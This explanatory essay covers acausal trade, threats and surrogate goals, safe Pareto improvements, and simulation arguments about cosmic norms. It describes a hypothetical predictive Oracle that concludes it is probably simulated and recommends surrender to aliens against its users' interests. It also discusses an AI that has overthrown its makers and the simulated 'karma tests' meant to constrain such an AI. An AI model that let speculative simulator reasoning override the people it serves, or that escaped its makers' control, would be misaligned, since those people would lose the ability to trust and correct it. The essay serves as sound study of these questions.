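An agent that cares only about paperclips doesn't mind suffering, so it loses only the resources it uses to create it. Suppose compliance would gain this agent a star's worth of paperclips, and punishing refusal would use up a thousandth of a star. The agent can then expect to gain from making the threat if the chance of compliance is above one in 1,001. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so a thousandth of one could support 10²². A classical utilitarian would lose far more by carrying out the same punishment, because he would also count the victims' suffering as a loss.

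The case for refusing threats is also weaker when suffering takes few resources to create, because the threatened punishment can then be much worse. In the earlier example of imperfect prediction, with a punishment 10,000 times as bad as complying, refusal would be the better policy only if the threatener predicted correctly more than 99.99% of the time.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers threats from extortion or escalating conflict an important source of s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering). The worst outcome happens when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out.

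People who aren't negative utilitarians also have a reason to prevent this. According to Sotala and Gloor, astronomical suffering is worth avoiding under nearly all plausible value systems, though classical utilitarians might accept it if even more happiness couldn't be achieved without it. Carrying out a punishment after a threat has failed creates no happiness for anyone.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann's proposal is to make failed threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by a research group concerned with reducing suffering, Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 and Baumann first published it in 2017. It works like this:

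1. Bob can threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money.
2. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.
3. Bob learns of this and threatens to make the sphere instead.
4. Alice is as likely to pay as she would have been if he had threatened her life, so Bob loses nothing by switching.
5. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the only result is a platinum sphere.

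A negative utilitarian could use the same method to deflect threats of suffering. With the payoffs from the earlier threat example, she loses 5 by giving in and 10 if the threatener punishes her, while he gains 5 or loses 1. If she gives in 80% of the time, she loses an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. With the surrogate, the punishment causes her no loss by her original standard, so her average loss is only 0.8 × 5 = 4. The threatener's average gain is 3.8 in both cases.

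Baumann wants a surrogate goal to leave the threatener's prospects unchanged. If the surrogate made threats less profitable, the threatener might punish people for adopting one, and would aim the punishment at their original goals. If it made threats more profitable, he would make more of them. The surrogate should also be something that rarely comes up otherwise, so that Alice doesn't waste effort on it. Its badness should grow with its size, so that a threatener who wanted to raise the stakes could threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

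Meeting all these conditions at once is hard. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people learn what an agent values mainly by watching what it does. An agent that ignores platinum spheres in everyday life gives them no evidence that it cares about spheres.

The target may also not know how much the threatener would lose by carrying out a threat. Suppose he would lose 2 instead of 1 by making the sphere. Threatening to make it is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 to him, so he goes back to threatening suffering, which is worth 3.8. To prevent this, she would have to give in to threats about the sphere at least 83% of the time. Her average loss would rise from 4 to about 4.1, which is still much less than 6, but she has to decide how often to give in without knowing how often is enough.

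In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models. Their surrogate threat was to burn money. For example, someone who would have spent $100 on advertisements attacking a business could threaten to burn the $100 instead. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate one, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Training the model on suitable examples worked much better than simply instructing it to do so. Having it detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh context also worked much better than instruction. The fresh context matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in.

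A person who adopted a surrogate goal would face the same temptation. She might also want to get rid of the goal or protect it with a second surrogate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded from this that the idea fails. Baumann replies that she could commit to keeping her new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't have to change her goals, because she could follow a policy of treating threats about the sphere as seriously as threats of suffering.

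### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call such a change "safe" if it is guaranteed to make nobody worse off however the players would have behaved, so nobody has to estimate how likely a conflict was. Surrogate goals are a special case.

In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission. By default, each commission raises an army, since an unarmed country would be invaded, and then chooses whether to demand the desert. If both demand it, the countries go to war.

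The two parliaments can instead tell their commissions to raise no army and send only their countries' leaders. If both leaders demand the desert, the result is harmless, but the commissions must treat it as if it were as bad as war.

| | Real payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
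| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. So the leaders will clash in exactly the cases where there would have been a war. The parliaments don't need to know how often that would happen. For example, if each side would have made its demand one time in four, each gets 0.75 on average with armies and 1 without.

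Each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other's, and must be able to see them. Under the real payoffs without armies, demanding the desert is always the better choice, so if a parliament secretly told its commission to follow those payoffs, the commission would always demand it. If the other side still demanded it only one time in four, the cheating country would average 1.75 and the honest one 0.25, which is less than the 0.75 the honest country would have had with armies.

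Later proposals rely on different kinds of evidence. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes two countries that both claim a seaway. They agree in advance on what each pair of moves will lead to, and then each writes its move on a piece of paper. If both write the aggressive move, which would originally have led to a war with a payoff of −10 for each, they toss a coin between that war and a peaceful settlement worth 2 to each, for an average of −4. The agreement turns every original payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so neither country has a reason to write anything other than the move it would have made in the real dispute. Nobody needs to know how either country made its decision, but somebody has to check that both do what the papers require.

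Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the players destroy some of their own gains, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result. These options made safe improvements possible in many more randomly generated games, particularly when the players could pay each other.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé consider programs that renegotiate after making incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with one agent that demands 50% of a resource and another that demands 80% and would trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep their demands but agree to fight without the device if those demands clash. However, an agent who expects a milder conflict might demand more. To rule this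 out, each side would need to know what the other would have demanded without the agreement.

### When the threatener cannot observe the defence

A surrogate goal helps against a threatener in another world only if he predicts that his target has one, or would act as if she had one. Baumann points out that the threatener chooses his threat based on what he believes her goals are. If he doesn't believe in the surrogate, he threatens what she originally cared about, and she is no worse off than before. In the example above, her average loss is 6 − 2*r*, where *r* is the probability that he predicts the surrogate correctly.

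In one respect, surrogate goals are more promising than they seem. A threatener has to predict whether his target would comply, and if he could do that from a detailed model of her reasoning, he could probably find her surrogate goal there too. But he may know only that agents who hate suffering are common. That could be enough for him to threaten them all, though he would never guess from it that a target's surrogate goal concerned a sphere 42.82 cm across. A surrogate goal about threateners burning their own computing power would be easier to guess, since every threatener of this kind has some.

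The surrogate also has to be the same for many agents. Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives, who also want her to live, each adopt a different surrogate. Bob may then prefer to threaten Alice's life, because this puts pressure on the whole family. Likewise, if 100 negative utilitarians each choose a different object, threatening to make one of those objects influences only one agent, while threatening to cause suffering influences all 100. The agents would have to choose the same object without communicating, and each might be tempted to choose a less popular one that attracted fewer threats.

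The most serious difficulty is that the target has to make concessions to prevent something she doesn't mind. A negative utilitarian might even be glad to see an indifferent agent burn its computing power, because it would have less left for creating suffering. If the threatener predicts that she will refuse for this reason, he will threaten suffering instead. The defence therefore depends on her following an updateless policy of conceding even when the threat is harmless, and on his being able to tell this policy from a bluff.

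Safe Pareto improvements that require both sides to change their behaviour are even harder to achieve, because distant agents can't pay each other or inspect each other's papers afterwards. The approach in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* relies on AI systems that can verify each other's decision algorithms, for example by reading source code. The paper also warns that such transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible. Agents in separate worlds would have to infer each other's algorithms instead of reading them. In the desert example, a country that wrongly inferred that its rival was honest did worse than if it had raised an army.

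### Moral trade

The same difference in values that makes a negative utilitarian easy to threaten can make her a good trading partner. Ord calls a trade "moral" if a difference in moral views makes it possible. For example, Victoria cares most about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

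People with directly opposed goals can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies this to a dispute about suffering in nature. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to eliminate most of them because of the suffering they contain. If each side has an even chance of winning complete control, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik suggests this might be worth about 60 to each.

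The compromise works because each side first gets what matters most to it. An agent that valued a happy brain by the square of its size would rather fight, since a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe would be worth twice as much to it as a guaranteed half. Distant agents, however, cannot conquer each other, so without a deal each keeps its own world.

### A deal between two utilitarians

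Suppose a classical utilitarian controls a world with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and an absolute negative utilitarian controls an empty one. The classical utilitarian changes his world to have 95 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and the negative utilitarian lets hers hold 50 units of happiness and no suffering. Total suffering falls from 10 to 1, and total happiness minus suffering rises from 90 to 144. Both prefer the result, and she gives up nothing she values.

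But a classical utilitarian would exchange 5 units of happiness for 9 fewer units of suffering without any deal, because this raises the balance in his own world from 90 to 94. If he would have done so anyway, she gets nothing in return for her happy world. He has something to offer her only if reducing suffering makes his world worse by his own standard. Suppose he must instead give up 15 units of happiness, so that his world ends up with 85 units of happiness and 1 of suffering.

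| | Total suffering | Total happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 90 |
| He makes the cheap change on his own | 1 | 94 |
| Deal with the cheap change | 1 | 144 |
| Deal with the expensive change | 1 | 134 |

Suppose he makes the change that loses him 6 units in his own world, in return for 50 units from hers. If they can't communicate, he should do this only if it makes her at least 12 percentage points more likely to do her part. She needs almost no assurance if her world is certain to contain no suffering. But if its 50 units of happiness came with 1 unit of suffering, she should do her part only if that makes him at least 11 points more likely to prevent the 9 units of suffering in his world.

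Trust is a problem even when people can talk. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, an agent should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and her reputation won't suffer. This applies to both parties here, unless they accept acausal reasons for keeping the deal. Tomasik worries that even galaxies able to exchange messages couldn't verify that the others were keeping their agreements, since a galaxy might destroy the inspectors sent to it.

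Ord also distinguishes trust that the other side will deliver from counterfactual trust, which is trust that it wouldn't have done the same thing without a deal. The negative utilitarian has a further reason to worry about counterfactual trust. If she is known to reward agents whenever their worlds contain less suffering than they were going to, others have a motive to plan more suffering so that she will reward them for reducing it. Suppose the classical utilitarian's world would normally contain 10 units of suffering, but he plans for 30 because he expects a reward for avoiding the extra 20. His offer to avoid them is a threat. She should reward only reductions below 10, but to do that she has to know what he would have done if she had never been willing to reward him. Ord thinks even Paul couldn't be sure whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway.

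## When many simulators want different things

The earlier examples included only the negative utilitarian's offer. But a civilization that hopes to gain something from simulators has to consider every possible simulator, and many may not care about suffering at all.

### The many-gods objection

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because God may reward them with eternal happiness. Critics have long replied that there might be other gods, some of whom would punish believers in Pascal's God. The same objection applies to simulators, because for each one that rewards an act, another may reward the opposite act.

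To see whether the incentives cancel out, a civilization can add them up. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of simulators of kind *i*, and *R*ᵢ the reward they give. The net incentive to be kind rather than cruel is

Σ *w*ᵢ × [*R*ᵢ(kind) − *R*ᵢ(cruel)].

If the civilization suspects that it is in a simulation, *w*ᵢ is its credence that simulators of kind *i* are running it. If it wants copies of itself elsewhere, *w*ᵢ is the probability that such simulators exist and will keep to their policy.

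Suppose there are two kinds. Suffering-averse simulators reward kind worlds, and expansionist ones reward large and cruel worlds, perhaps because kindness slows growth.

| Simulators | Weight | Reward for a kind world | Reward for a large, cruel world | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-averse | 0.2 | 50 | 0 | +10 |
| Expansionist | 0.3 | 0 | 40 | −12 |
| Total | | | | −2 |

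The cruel world wins by 12 to 10, although the suffering-averse simulators offer more. They would have to offer more than 60 to change this. But if they offer copies, they can run only so many before the copies contain more suffering than the policy prevents. Expansionists who like populous worlds have no such limit, so they would probably outbid the suffering-averse simulators.

The two kinds of simulator may have partly compatible goals, however. Expansionists want size, and cruelty is only a side effect. They might offer a reward of 30 for a kind world that was nearly as large. The suffering-averse simulators might offer only 40 for it, since a large kind world contains more suffering than a small one. This world would be worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 17 to the civilization, more than either of the others.

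The rewards are also unlikely to cancel exactly, because evolution and engineering presumably produce some goals far more often than their opposites. But a civilization that can't tell whether kindness or cruelty earns the net reward can expect to gain little more than if the rewards did cancel. If it is 51% confident of a net reward of 50 for kindness and 49% confident of a net reward of 50 for cruelty, its expected gain from being kind is only 1.

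### What sets the weights

Having more computing power gives simulators more weight because they can run more simulations, but it adds little if they don't want to simulate anyone. For example, suppose expansionists own 90% of all computing power and use a thirtieth of their share to simulate civilizations like ours, while suffering-averse agents own 10% and use a fifth of theirs. Expansionists then devote 3% of all computing power to these simulations and suffering-averse agents devote 2%, the same ratio as in the table.

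The simplicity of the simulators' universe may matter too. Some people propose that if every mathematically possible universe exists, those with shorter complete descriptions should get more weight. In the usual version, each additional bit halves the weight. If the suffering-averse simulators' universe had a description one bit shorter than the expansionists', the ratio of their weights would change from 2:3 to 4:3. Kindness would then be favored by 200 to 120, but nobody knows how to compare the universes of unknown simulators to within one bit.

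### The Oracle and the Solomonoff prior

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised a method of prediction based on simplicity. An ideal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and bases its predictions on what those programs would output next. The initial weights are called the Solomonoff prior. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued that this prior is "malign" because some short programs describe universes whose inhabitants might run simulations to manipulate anyone who relies on the prior.

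In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, Matolcsi argues that this worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff's method. The Oracle in his story, which hands a planet to aliens, is a machine built to predict the observable results of decisions. Humans ask it how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of having gone to war with the aliens or of having given in to their demands. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. The Oracle reasons as follows:

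1. A short simulation containing only an Oracle and its observations is cheap, so there may be millions of them for each real decision of this kind. It is therefore probably in one.
2. A likely reason for running such simulations is to influence Oracles in base worlds.
3. Human values are unusual among civilizations and the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens.
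4. They will therefore show the Oracle a satisfied President if it recommends giving in, and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war.
5. Giving in is therefore more likely to lead to the President's approval.

The third step amounts to a judgement about whether the net-incentive sum is positive or negative. Matolcsi adds that all possible simulators share one interest, which is that we hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and in what proportions, and then serves those values.

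In Matolcsi's version, simulators gain influence by having enough resources to run a great many simulations. In the original version, they may run only one, but it has a lot of weight because they live in a simple universe and run it in a place that is easy to describe. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same.

He concludes that people should base decisions on expected value, not on probabilities alone. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated Oracles for each real one. The simulated Presidents always approve of giving in and never of war, while the real President has a 90% chance of approving of war and a 10% chance of approving of giving in. The Oracle correctly reports a 99.9% chance of approval for giving in and less than 0.1% for war. But if the real decision affects a billion units of resources and each simulated one affects a single unit, choosing war over giving in gains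 an expected 800 million units in the real world and loses 1,000 in the simulations.

Matolcsi believes that he is probably in a short simulation whenever he writes about simulations, because simulators would be especially interested in such moments. He thinks there is a decent chance he will see a message of thanks in the sky before they switch him off. But he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because the money would be worthless to him if he won. He tries to act roughly as if he lived in a base world, because his choices matter most there. He admits that he has no good answer for someone who is selfish.

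The same correction applies to the kind civilization. The weights in the table add up to 0.5, which leaves a 0.5 chance that neither type of simulator is involved. If the civilization would prefer being kind by more than 4 units in that case, that preference, multiplied by 0.5, outweighs the expansionists' advantage of 2.

### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks a civilization should ask which norms nearly all civilizations would accept on reflection, rather than dwell on individual simulators and their demands. He calls this acausal normalcy because he expects those norms to be much like ordinary human decency. He sees moral philosophy as a rough attempt to find them.

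Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Distant civilizations should get our consent before filling our region with copies of themselves, just as people should get someone's consent before entering her home. He doesn't claim that everyone obeys such norms, or that AI systems would automatically discover and follow them.

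He also argues that the norms won't require species to stop existing, since most existing species want to continue and wouldn't agree to such a rule. An absolute negative utilitarian, who thinks no world is better than an empty one, would be heavily outvoted.

Wei Dai asked why distant civilizations would settle on norms instead of merging all their values into a single utility function. Critch answered that merging makes a civilization vulnerable, because a partner could exaggerate its preferences to get more of what it wants. Civilizations would therefore need norms about boundaries before deciding whether to merge. Dai also suggested that most participants might be AIs that other civilizations had created by accident and failed to control, and what those AIs would agree to is even harder to guess.

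### Schelling goodness

Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, tries to explain how strangers with no shared history could identify the same norms. He begins with an example based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but haven't said where or when, and the phone network is down. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose the most obvious place and time. If ten strangers join them, the Eiffel Tower becomes an even safer guess. More people then think the trip is worthwhile, which makes the guess safer still.

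Critch applies this to moral questions. An act is "Schelling-good" for a population if "good" would be the members' most common answer when each is asked separately whether the act is good or bad, and all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. In the cosmic version, the population includes every kind of intelligent civilization. He argues that its answer about stealing would be "bad":

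1. Any being or group needs some of its plans and resources to be stable, so a norm against stealing helps civilizations of every size to survive and grow.
2. It is hard to describe a thriving civilization whose prevailing norm is that stealing is good.
3. This difference is easy to notice.
4. Beings who are trying to agree will expect others to notice it too, so they will converge on "bad".

A civilization can recognise this answer without living by it. Critch imagines a norm that only 1% of the population follows. It is still the Schelling answer because almost nobody follows its opposite and its benefits are easy to see. He also grants that simple arguments can mislead. Perhaps 20% of beings favour "bad" for a simple reason and 10% favour "good" for another simple reason, while 70% favour "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We might then wrongly guess "bad".

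If Critch is right, his argument could partly answer the many-gods objection. A simulator who wants to influence strangers has to reward something they can guess, so it has a reason to choose acts that stand out, such as honesty or fair trade. But growth stands out as well, and Critch derives his norms from what helps civilizations survive, grow and reproduce, which is a very good starting point for an expansionist simulator.

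His norms also offer little protection to many of those who suffer. He defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent "capable of mutual coordination", and he excludes stable predation and parasitism, so a civilization could obey the norm against stealing while keeping billions of animals in misery.

Several commenters doubted that other civilizations would ask the same questions. One suggested that a civilization that robs outsiders would treat stealing from its own members and stealing from outsiders as separate questions with different answers. Critch replied that theft between groups is theft on a larger scale, and harms any larger society the groups could form. Another commenter imagined a planet of many AI agents that all serve one central intelligence. These agents would constantly take resources from each other, because asking permission wastes time, and might never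 think of stealing as a moral issue.

A third commenter asked whether Critch's argument covers harm to civilizations that can never meet. Critch replied that he doesn't expect morality to treat causal and acausal cases differently in the end. But the commenter had a point, because a civilization that harms only those it can never meet doesn't damage any society it could belong to.

### The cosmic host

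In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of simulators, galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligent AIs or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because we may be in a simulation and because the universe may be large enough to contain very advanced civilizations.

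The members of the host might share norms for several reasons. Advanced societies may converge on the same values as they learn more and redesign themselves. For all anyone knows, AIs that escape their makers' control might nearly always end up with the same goal. Members who want different things could still coordinate by modelling each other's choices. Even enemies may want a common norm, just as two countries at war may both want a stronger power to make them stop.

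Bostrom argues that humanity would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms, and to make sure any superintelligence it builds respects them too. He compares us to a passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with several people who all want the window open. She should respect their wishes even if she is strong enough to close it. He also suggests that a calculating, maximising attitude might be wrong. If the host agreed, it might not be impressed by a civilization that was kind only because it had a net incentive to be.

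Bostrom allows that the host's members might be indifferent to each other's aims or work against each other, in which case a newcomer would still have to weigh rival demands. He also leaves open how much each member's wishes would count. He lists several possible rules, including one vote per person, per civilization or per joule of usable energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. He thinks we shouldn't simply choose the rule that seems fairest to us and insist on it.

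The choice of rule could easily determine whether the host cares about suffering. Imagine 90 suffering-averse civilizations with one unit of energy each and 10 expansionist ones with 100 units each. The suffering-averse side has 90% of the votes if each civilization gets one vote, but about 8% if votes are allocated by energy. If Buhler is right that the civilizations with the most resources tend to care little about suffering, norms that reflect power would give negative utilitarians little of what they want.

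Trade could shift the balance towards widely shared values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who can each fund either simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or "consensium", an imaginary good that everybody values. If each person funds what she alone wants, each gets a utility of 1. If they all agree to fund consensium, each gets 1,000. Such a deal might help relieve suffering if many powerful agents cared slightly about doing so. But it requires agents to have both private and shared goals, and Forethought says it isn't clear that they will.

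### Karma tests

In *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, the simulators test how a strong agent treats the weak by letting it believe that it rules its universe. They reward a merciful agent with resources in their own world and give a harsh one less, but they don't punish it severely, because they may be in a test themselves.

An AI that has defeated its makers might reason that makers always lose, so no maker anywhere could be running such a test. To prevent this, the simulators would edit the minds of the agents they test so that false mathematics and logic seemed correct. A real AI could then never be certain that its proofs were sound. The author doesn't expect this to give an AI strong evidence that it is in a test, only a remote possibility it can't rule out. That might persuade it to set aside a billionth of its resources for the weak, which would be ten trillion stars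 if it had 10²² within reach.

The many-gods objection applies here too. If the reward for passing the test equals what the AI already has, the AI should make this sacrifice only if the probability of tests that reward mercy exceeds the probability of tests that reward harshness by more than one in a billion. If those probabilities were 3 and 2.5 in a billion, the difference would be too small, and the AI should keep everything.

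The author thinks there is a reason for tests to favour mercy. In any conflict, the side that fears total defeat would like the winner to suspect that somebody is testing it. A critic objected that a civilization that knew how to control its AIs would have no motive to run such tests, and that humans running them to fool a superintelligence would provide little evidence about what others do. The author replies that other civilizations may have other conflicts. But the side that fears defeat can run its tests only if it wins, or at least survives with enough computing power.

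Matolcsi raised a different problem, that the AI wouldn't know whom to be kind to. The simulators might be crystal people who care only about preserving rocks. The author answered that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, since there is plenty of room. Matolcsi replied that there isn't enough room if almost anything counts as an agent and if agents who don't exist yet count too. The author also argued that beings who love torture are probably rare, because evolution tends not to produce them. Matolcsi pointed out that beings in a world with different logic needn't have evolved.

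He recommends starting with quantum branches that split from ours recently. The winners in those branches, whether humans or AIs, would know roughly what the others want and could make deals with one another first, then deal with more distant groups as a coalition. He agrees that trade with worlds whose logic differs from ours may eventually be worth trying, but sees a decent chance that it won't work at all.

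### Infinitely many worlds

All these sums assume that the total is well defined. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, explains why it may not be. An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, so the total good and total bad are both infinite. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total doesn't change it, and subtracting one infinite total from the other gives no definite answer. A utilitarian who simply adds up value would have to conclude that it makes no difference whether she prevents a famine or causes one. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis".

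One repair is to compare two worlds over finite sets of places. The first world is better if, starting from any finite set, we can add places until the first world has the higher total and keeps it whatever finite set of places we add next. By this test, an act that adds 50 units of happiness in one place and changes nothing else makes the world better.

Acausal influence makes the problem harder. Suppose an agent's policy is evidence about what infinitely many similar agents do, and it correlates with 50 more units of value in infinitely many worlds and 40 fewer in infinitely many others. However far ahead the policy is after we count some of these worlds, counting enough of the worse ones will put it behind, so the test gives no verdict. A natural order would help, but separate universes don't have one. Days do, so we can say that an immortal whose daily well-being is 3, 2, 3, 2 and so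 on is better off than one whose daily well-being is 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, because her running total is always higher after the third day.

If the kinds of simulator have no natural order, even the sign of the net incentive can be arbitrary. Suppose they are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and kind *n* has a weight of 1/2ⁿ and offers a reward of 2ⁿ/*n*. Odd-numbered kinds reward kindness and even-numbered ones reward cruelty. Added in numerical order, the weighted rewards are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which total about 0.69 in favour of kindness. But if the same terms are added by repeatedly taking the next odd-numbered kind and then the next eight even-numbered ones, they total about 0.35 in favour of cruelty.

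This can't happen if the weights add up to a finite number and no reward exceeds some fixed limit. But the weights still have to be chosen. Matolcsi weights by length of description for lack of anything better, though he finds it very strange to apply this to moments within a universe. A friend who accepts this measure told him that humanity had benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, since experiences near such a conspicuous object have shorter descriptions and so matter more. By the same logic, a simulator could gain influence by moving its computer next to a landmark, without running any more simulations.
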